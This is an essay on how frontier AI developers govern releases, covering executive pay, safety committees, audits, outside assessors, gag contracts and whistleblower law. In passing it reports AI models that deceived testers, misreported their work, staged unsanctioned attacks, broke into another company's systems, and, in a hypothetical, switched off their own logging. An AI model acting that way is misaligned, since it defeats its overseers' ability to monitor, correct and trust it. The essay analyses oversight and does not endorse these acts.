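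Delaying pay also weakens accountability, because an employee with millions of dollars still to vest has more to lose by resigning in protest or angering managers. If managers can cancel the equity, as OpenAI once threatened to do to departing staff who would not sign its exit terms, they can use deferred pay to silence people. To prevent this, someone independent of management would have to decide when an employee forfeits that pay.

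William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed a different kind of deferral in 2014. Banks would hold back part of senior managers' pay as debt for several years and use it to pay any large fine. The managers would not gain from a higher share price but could lose the money after serious misconduct. An AI developer could hold back a fixed sum on similar terms, but the sum would have to be large to influence someone with 245 million shares.

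### Paying for safety

A company can also make part of an executive's pay depend on safety. In 2024, after government investigators criticised its security, Microsoft announced that cybersecurity would decide a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses. This gives a board a regular occasion to ask what an executive has done about security, but the sums are usually small compared with the value of the executive's shares. If Anthropic paid Amodei a safety bonus equal to his whole salary, it would be about 1/3,000 of what he would gain if the share price rose 10 percent.

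A bonus can also reward the wrong result. The drilling company Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people. Transocean described that year as its best ever for safety and still paid its executives safety bonuses, because its formula relied heavily on the overall rate of incidents. If an AI developer paid its testers according to how few dangerous results they recorded, they would have a financial reason not to look for them. The developer could instead pay testers for finding serious faults, as many software companies do with outside hackers.

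### Donation pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Infobae reports that Amodei announced the pledge in January 2026 and warned that the concentration of wealth from AI could destabilise society. If he honours the pledge, he will still keep about $407 million of his $2.04 billion gain from the imagined release, which is more than 500 times his salary.

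About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Under the terms set out in Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026), employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, which the company matches three to one. Later recruits can pledge a quarter, which the company matches one for one.

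A pledge reduces a person's private gain, but the share price matters no less to someone who cares about the charity. Suppose the tester joined early, all her shares have vested and she has pledged 60,000 of them. The company adds 180,000, so her charities will receive 240,000 shares. The 10 percent rise now brings her $498,000 and the charities $1.99 million. The pledge has therefore raised the amount that depends on the release from $996,000 to nearly $2.5 million, most of which would go to causes she chose.

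UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimates of about $23 billion in employees' pledges and $53 billion from the company. These estimates depend on the share price and on employees keeping their promises. Much of the money will probably go to research on AI safety and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations. Some of the people best placed to criticise Anthropic may therefore depend on its share price for funding.

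Anthropic has also given 5 percent of its shares to its own charitable fund. The fund can receive another 2 percent of the company each time the company's valuation passes a set threshold, starting at about $124.50 a share. An executive could sincerely argue that a profitable release would help pay for the mission, and so would find it harder to see the release as a conflict of interest.

### Decision-makers without shares

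Keeping equity away from the few people who judge releases is more practical than limiting it for everyone. Anthropic's trustees already work without equity, for fees of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. But removing equity does not guarantee good judgement. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and its board still lost trust in him. A chief executive without equity can still want power or fame, or have investments in companies that do business with the developer.

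Employees who join a release committee would already own shares. Politicians often put their investments in a blind trust, whose manager buys and sells without telling them. This doesn't help while the trust still holds the original shares, because the owner knows what she put in. The trustee would have to sell those shares and buy something unrelated to AI, and the company would have to lift any restrictions on the sale. If all nine objectors to the Monday release joined such a committee and each owned as much as the tester, their trustees would have to sell about $90 million of stock, which is less than 0.05% of what Anthropic's employees own.

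## Safety committees, internal audit and outside assessors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have committees or officers who review releases, but employees do not elect them. At OpenAI, a planned release would go from the testers to an advisory group and then to the chief executive, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board could still halt it.

### From the testers to the chief executive

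OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers models that could cause severe harm through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself. Models that reach the first of its two capability thresholds, High, need adequate safeguards before release. Models that reach the second, Critical, also need them during development.

OpenAI's nine testers are employees whom managers appoint. They begin with automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. The company's Safety Advisory Group receives a report with the results and any observations that might change how the group interprets them. The testers' objections would reach the group only if whoever compiled the report thought them worth including.

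Testers can also run out of time. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the final tests of its GPT-4o model into one week, and that staff had planned a launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the Safety Advisory Group as a group of internal safety leaders whom the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. Members receive a report on the planned safeguards and can recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger protections. OpenAI wants their recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk of severe harm.

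The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own, but it must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

| Who | Appointed by | What they see | Power over the release |
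|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Managers | The model and their own results | None |
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Recommends |
| Chief executive | OpenAI Group's board | The group's advice and anything else he asks for | Decides |
| Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Managers' briefings and any reports it demands | Can delay or halt |
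| Outside assessors | Usually OpenAI | What OpenAI gives them | None |

### The board's safety committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University became its chair. Fortune (2025) reported that California and Delaware had made Kolter's oversight a key part of their 2025 agreements with OpenAI. Under the California agreement, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the Foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing that power.

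The committee can also consider more kinds of harm than the advisory group does under the framework. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which could include harm to people's mental health from a badly designed chatbot. He would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

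A committee of part-time directors depends on managers to tell it when something has gone wrong. In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board meant to approve releases, but Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without its approval. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), nobody mentioned the test to OpenAI's independent directors during a six-hour board meeting. They learned of it because an employee stopped one of them in the hallway on the way out.

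Paul Christiano, who can question technical evidence in detail, joined the committee in September 2026. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he remains a senior adviser to the government but will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations, so the government loses his help with evaluations.

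Christiano seems fairly independent of management. He has said that he holds no OpenAI equity. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, he wrote on joining that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But some other safety researchers feared that working with the company would make him less candid in public. Staff had no vote on his appointment, because the Foundation's board chooses its own members.

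### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* (The Business Times) reported that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement to CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting on its work to users (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

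OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is the best-documented case of safety tests stopping a frontier model's release. The decision hurt OpenAI. Its developer conference was the next day, and *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) noted that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic.

Neither news report names the person or body that made the decision. If the framework applied, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated, presumably on the Safety Advisory Group's advice. But a model can overstep its instructions and misreport its work without crossing any of the framework's thresholds, so Jain's department may have applied a separate standard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, which leaves open whether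 either body considered this one.

Most likely, Jain's department reported that the model had failed and senior managers agreed not to release it. The managers had other reasons to agree, since Altman had called for slower AI development earlier that month and OpenAI faced criticism because its models had broken into other organisations' systems during the summer. Test results can evidently stop a valuable release when managers are willing to act on them, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee would have stopped this one if Altman had wanted to go ahead.

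Jackson agreed with the decision but thought a private company should not make it. He pointed out that Anthropic could take advantage of the delay, and that companies further behind had even stronger incentives to release models despite safety concerns.

Jain had become interim head of the safety department in July, after Johannes Heidecke left. In the same reorganisation, OpenAI put the department under Amelia Glaese, its vice president for research and safety. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change as a way to give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development and launch decisions. The drawback is that the people who judge the research now report to an executive also responsible for producing it.

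An executive with that much authority can act quickly. On 7 August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter security requirements. It also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Glaese said teams could not resume until they met the requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). A board committee could hardly have stopped so much work as quickly, but managers acted only after the break-in.

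OpenAI's managers also write the rules that they apply. In August the company was revising the Preparedness Framework, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's related *Frontier Governance Framework* allows the advisory group, executive leadership and the heads of several departments to propose changes to it, but not other employees. Managers present material changes to the board committee "for oversight", so the committee may not have to approve them.

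Managers can also abolish internal bodies. In early 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that OpenAI had broken up a seven-person team created in 2024 to promote its mission. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is harder to remove because the company would have to notify the attorneys general first.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, the responsible scaling officer helps decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Under the version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in October 2024, the officer and the chief executive made this decision together, and they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead with a model that needed stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone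 make a biological or chemical weapon.

An officer who can withhold agreement has more power than a group that only advises. Jared Kaplan, who took such a post at Anthropic in 2024, is one of the company's co-founders. He knows the technology and is hard to sideline, but he has at least as much at stake in the company's success as the chief executive's other close colleagues.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It dropped a promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind, and committed to publishing regular risk reports instead. In some cases, outside reviewers will see a nearly complete version of a report and comment on it publicly. The reviewers cannot delay a model, though their comments could embarrass the company.

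Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior managers. Co-founder Shane Legg has led the AGI Safety Council, and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim has co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Under the 2025 versions of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, when a model comes close to a dangerous capability, one of these councils or a similar body at Google must approve the response plan. Google has not published the councils' deliberations. In a rare reported case of such a process ending in refusal, Google withdrew from the drone-swarm competition after an internal ethics review.

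### The three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide risk control into three "lines of defence". The first line is the people whose work creates the risk, such as the researchers who train a model and the managers who sell it. The second is specialists in risk and compliance, who set standards and challenge the first line. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do their jobs and reports to the board.

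Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied this model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). At OpenAI, the testers and the Safety Advisory Group mostly do the work of the second line, and an internal auditor could naturally report to the board committee. But the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions legal and compliance reviews, not an internal audit unit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which that framework is meant to satisfy, calls for developers to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that their risk controls work.

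In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues that boards need to know whether their company's tests and safeguards work, because dangerous capabilities can appear unnoticed and the company may be unable to undo the harm once a model is public. Boards mostly hear about these tests and safeguards from the managers responsible for them. An internal auditor could find the weak points, give the board a more accurate picture and receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett concedes that this might not be enough, but thinks developers should at least adopt practices that other industries already use.

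An internal auditor would review the records rather than retest the Monday model. She would check whether all nine objections reached the advisory group, whether anyone changed a threshold after seeing the score, and whether the testers had only a week because the marketing department had already chosen the date. She couldn't stop the release either, but she could report her findings to people who can.

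WorldCom, an American telecoms company, is a famous example of internal audit working. In 2002 its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, was examining suspicious accounts when her boss, the chief financial officer, asked her to postpone the work. She carried on and took her findings to the chair of the board's audit committee. Her team had uncovered $3.8 billion of false accounting that the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed, and the board dismissed the chief financial officer.

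Cooper's team understood accounts, but few auditors understand frontier models, and most people who do already work in the teams an auditor would examine. This is a serious objection to relying on audit to judge whether a test was well designed, but it matters less for procedural failures. For example, anyone with access to the records could have seen that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval.

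Internal auditors can become too close to management. If executives set an auditor's budget and bonus, or she hopes to move into a research team later, she has reasons to be lenient. The board could instead control her pay and dismissal, and give her no equity. It would have more trouble preventing the sympathy that develops between people who work in the same building for years.

An audit can do harm by reassuring a board that should be worried. After the financial crisis, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the "three lines of defence" model had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and the staff who were supposed to challenge traders lacked the status to do it. An AI developer that hired junior auditors to question its leading researchers would risk the same result.

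Staff attitudes can also weaken audits. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was also the governance officer. They turned parts of the EU's AI Act into 14 requirements and asked the developers how to meet them. The developers were interested in requirements that helped users or their own work, but saw those meant for verification as box-ticking. One small company with no high-risk products is not representative of frontier developers. Still, auditors rely on records that other people fill in, and those records will be worse if testers think nobody uses them.

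### Outside assessors and the new rules

Outside assessors usually depend on the company for access, though their careers do not depend on it. OpenAI asks third parties to evaluate a model if it decides the release warrants it and if suitable testers are available. Even a government body may report too late to affect a release. Jackson describes a study that the UK's AI Security Institute published on 28 September 2026, weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and used fake identities to deceive software developers.

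Assessors also need employees to talk to them frankly. Doing so became harder in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved their communications with METR, an independent evaluator.

On 9 September 2026, California enacted what The Straits Times calls the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. OpenAI supported it. Rules for auditors can make their reports more trustworthy, but developers also need a reason to hire auditors and act on their findings. July's House bill would give them a reason to hire auditors by making security audits compulsory, and the US Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors.

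The White House has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors should be in place a month before the standards they might be expected to apply.

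The accord could give Meta and SpaceX more outside scrutiny than they have had. But a company that ignores a voluntary commitment is more likely to displease the president than to be penalized in court, and his priorities may have changed by then. CBS News noted that in September Trump was calling fears that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax".

The companies are also supposed to hire their own auditors, which is a known weakness. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe a two-year experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely than the usual auditors to report falsely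 that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories they visited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of random assignment. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging whether a model is safe. But the companies could copy the arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign the auditors. That body would be independent of both the companies and the US government, which is one of their customers.

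### What staff can ask, and what an elected member would add

OpenAI lets any employee request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, unless the information is highly sensitive. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the framework. One of the nine testers could therefore learn, at least in outline, what the group had advised about Monday's release. But she cannot make its members explain why they discounted her objection, and she may not receive the summary until after the release.

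None of the three developers' published safety frameworks gives staff a vote on who sits on these bodies. The nearest evidence on what elected members might achieve comes from factories. Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl (1995) studied British manufacturers and found fewer serious injuries where unions appointed all the employee members of a joint safety committee than where managers handled safety alone. The study was observational, and later work on the same data found less clear results. Because factory workers are the ones who get hurt, they also have a stronger reason to insist on safety than an AI developer's staff do.

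An elected member, like an employee director, would therefore be useful mainly for the information she could bring. Testers could go to her about a test like the one in India, which OpenAI's directors learned about by chance.

On the Safety Advisory Group, she would see the full reports but could only argue for a recommendation that the chief executive could reject. On the board committee, she would have a vote on halting the release, but she would probably be outnumbered, and she would have to become a director of the Foundation, with a legal duty to its mission.

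A developer could more easily give her a seat on the advisory group and the right to send a written dissent directly to the board committee, which would have to answer before the release went ahead. She should hold no equity and serve a single fixed term, for the reasons that apply to any safety delegate. She could then tell Kolter and Christiano, without needing votes from the rest of the group, that nine of the fourteen testers had objected and that the testers had had only a week.

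## Open information and the right to speak out

A right to send the board a written dissent does little for a tester who doesn't know what managers have decided, or who expects to lose her job for dissenting. Unions, employee directors and safety committees also need employees who are informed and willing to speak out.

### Four flows of information

Management could share information about the Monday release with staff, staff could share it with the board, regulators or outside experts, and the company could share it with the public.

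Staff who want to petition, bargain or vote need information from management before a decision takes effect. Many of Google's employees learned of the Pentagon contract only after the company had signed it, when they could do little but protest. The nine testers, who know what the model did, may not know that the sales department has already promised a customer the release date.

The board can dismiss the chief executive, but it needs information from staff because it otherwise hears mostly from the managers it is supposed to judge. Volkswagen's engineers knew about the emissions software for years without its directors knowing.

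Regulators and outside experts matter most when the board sides with managers or when directors cannot tell whether a test was any good. A regulator may be able to impose a penalty, which an outside evaluator such as METR usually can't do. But the evaluator can understand the evidence and has no shares whose value depends on the release.

The public needs less detail, because customers can leave and voters can press for laws without seeing the full test records, parts of which would help an attacker. Regular public reports could also show whether the other information flows work, for instance by including the number of staff objections that reached the board.

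None of these flows can replace the others. The company could leave the nine objections out of a published summary of its tests, and only someone who had seen the records would notice. A leak to a newspaper would reach the public at once, but the company would not have to answer the paper's readers.

Contracts can block every flow except the first. A confidentiality clause forbids an employee to reveal the company's secrets, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even if it reveals nothing. For example, a former tester who called the company reckless based on its published reports would not breach confidentiality but could breach a non-disparagement clause.

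### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and never to mention that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose their vested equity. In two cases employees had seven days to sign, which left little time to find a lawyer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, though he believed this meant giving up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI could also make the subtler threat of excluding former employees from share sales. Its shares did not trade on a stock market, so former employees could usually sell them only in sales that the company organised.

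Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. It dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

The terms could deter criticism without OpenAI cancelling any shares, because an employee with $10 million in vested shares would have risked all of it by publishing one critical sentence. The secrecy clause also kept former staff from warning colleagues, so each person faced the terms alone and with a deadline. The Information reports that some former employees asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate.

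In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. The letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, asked companies to accept four principles.

1. The company will not forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish critics by interfering with their equity.
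2. Staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. Staff can discuss risks in public if they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not punish someone who reveals confidential information about risks after the other routes have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not help them, because it focuses on illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. This gap is still the main difficulty with whistleblower law.

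The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept because an employee would decide for herself that the other routes had failed, and she might be wrong about the danger or reveal more than necessary. But without it, a company could ignore all internal reports and still forbid the employees who made them from telling anyone else. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

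Later that summer Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked Altman how OpenAI protected whistleblowers and wanted to know whether federal intervention might be necessary. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns.

### DeepMind's lifelong clause

Google DeepMind's British contracts contained a similar promise to stay silent, though no reports mention a threat to equity. The clause became public on 21 October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, who had resigned over military work, told the BBC about it. The same day, another former researcher, Andreas Kirsch, posted the wording from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for whistleblowing. Kirsch had complained to Google in September through a formal whistleblowing disclosure and said nothing changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers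 Protest Lifetime Gag*.

After the interview, current staff reread their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform. The publicity led the company to change its position within two weeks, which Kirsch's disclosure had not done. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer forbade criticism after employment ends.

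New recruits can therefore criticise Google only after they leave. Staff with older contracts have only the executive's assurance, which a later executive could withdraw. On 1 December Steinhorn reported that the company was considering changing existing contracts too. Liguori told her that she had found no other frontier developer with such a restrictive clause.

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 already voids the clause where it would stop a worker from making a disclosure the Act protects. But much ordinary criticism remains unprotected. A researcher who calls a lawful military contract shameful is giving an opinion, not reporting a danger or a crime, so section 43J probably wouldn't help her. One DeepMind employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause and concluded that its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people".

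### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang lost their jobs at OpenAI in a dispute over how much employees could tell outside experts. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on monitoring a reasoning model's "chain of thought", the steps it writes out before it answers. Reading these steps is one of the few ways to find out what an AI agent intends to do. Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up.

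In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, drafted a proposal that developers avoid designs that let models reason for longer without writing their reasoning down. Balesni helped write a similar proposal inside OpenAI and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets before sharing it, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s reconstruction of the case, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

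OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to let METR investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company wanted to keep its intellectual property from METR, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not see enough. OpenAI then made Korbak its technical contact for the investigation. METR brought in Greenblatt to help analyse the logs, so part of Korbak's job was to talk to him. They used OpenAI's messaging system and Signal, an encrypted app.

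On 1 September The Information published a story about a technique that made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Security staff called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the Signal chats with him were set to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

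The three say managers gave them different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak says they told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni says they told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says they cited her access to an executive's email. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given Wang that access for recruiting and never removed it, even though she asked it to. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it immediately.

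All three researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. In a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, they also denied being the source for the Astra story. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying they had talked to outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

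OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), the company described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told reporters that the three had broken the rules more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It had not approved Signal for this use, but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

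Neither side has proved its case. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or what harm followed. It may have good reasons, since employment matters are normally private and describing a leaked secret can spread it further. But it could show the evidence to someone independent without publishing it. The researchers have not shown that their views on safety were the motive. They cannot produce the deleted messages, which might have cleared them. Korbak reasonably calls disappearing messages a basic security precaution, but they also prevent anyone from checking a conversation later.

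OpenAI's spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account, but Wang says she was told this access was the reason for her dismissal. The company had, however, tolerated open criticism from at least one of the three. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and was glad to be allowed to say so. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni later said that part of him hoped for a less sinister explanation, that tired and paranoid people had run the investigation badly.

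In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls the earlier case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024. Aschenbrenner says the real reason was a memo on weak security that he took to the board. He had also refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the directors resign, as Mowshowitz recounted at the time. In July 2024, OpenAI told the *New York Times* that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

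Employees may become afraid to speak even if OpenAI was right about all three dismissals. They have watched the company dismiss the employee who was its contact with METR without explaining publicly what he did wrong. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

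On 29 October twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast to keep releases on schedule. OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Representative Greg Casar, who led the group. The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

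### What staff may tell assessors

In September, before the dismissals, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. They will see internal models and training records that outsiders have rarely seen, but their access to employees is narrow.

OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors also cannot read the company's internal messages. A tester whose manager had ignored her objection could therefore raise it with the assessors only by revealing herself to the company.

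Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a reasonable case for this rule, because employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip. Sutskever's memo about Altman, for example, relied heavily on accounts he had not checked. But the rule also gives the company a say over evidence against itself. Apollo's main protection is that it can announce when OpenAI has refused to confirm something (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

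Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, has published similar terms for a six-week pilot with OpenAI that starts in December. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Transluce's report, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, and that Transluce can take complaints directly to the committee. This may be the most useful part of the arrangement, because it gives the committee information that managers cannot edit.

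Korbak thinks OpenAI is quietly abandoning Altman's promise. OpenAI says that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Anthropic goes further in its agreement with METR, telling employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. An employee who knows which subjects are forbidden can talk freely about everything else, while an OpenAI employee first has to find out whether she may talk at all.

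### A dangerous but lawful training run

The law gives employees some protection that does not depend on the company's goodwill. Suppose after the Monday release the company begins training a more powerful model. The researcher monitoring the run sees that the model has learned to switch off the software that records its actions. Her managers note the problem and continue training. Nobody has been hurt, the company has filed every required report, and no law forbids the run.

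The table sets out whom the main laws protect, who can receive a report, and what a court or agency can do if the company retaliates.

| Law | People protected | Permitted recipients | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues able to investigate | Lawsuit, court orders against retaliation, legal fees |
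| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Supervisors and public bodies, usually after telling the employer | Reinstatement, lost pay, a penalty of up to $10,000, punitive damages in serious cases |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, former staff and job applicants | Company channels and authorities; the public in limited cases | National remedies, including temporary relief; employer must justify its action |
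| Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees, agency workers and some contractors | Employer and listed regulators; others on stricter conditions | Uncapped compensation; temporary relief if the worker applies within seven days of dismissal |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Employees, former employees and contractors | Managers, federal agencies and Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

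California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to addressing the case directly. It protects a report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has not broken any law. The Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and it lists a model evading its developer's control as one of the causes.

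The researcher who monitors the run would qualify for protection because managing this kind of risk is her job. She needs reasonable cause for her belief, not proof, but the company could argue that turning off logs falls far short of killing 50 people. Most of her colleagues, such as a salesperson who learned of the problem or a contractor who rated the model's answers, would have no protection under these provisions because their jobs don't involve managing this kind of risk.

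SB 53 also helps warnings from staff reach the board. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must give these employees an anonymous way to report dangers and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. They must also brief directors and officers on the reports at least once a quarter. Quarterly briefings would be too slow for the Monday release, but they would prevent managers from keeping a serious warning from the board indefinitely.

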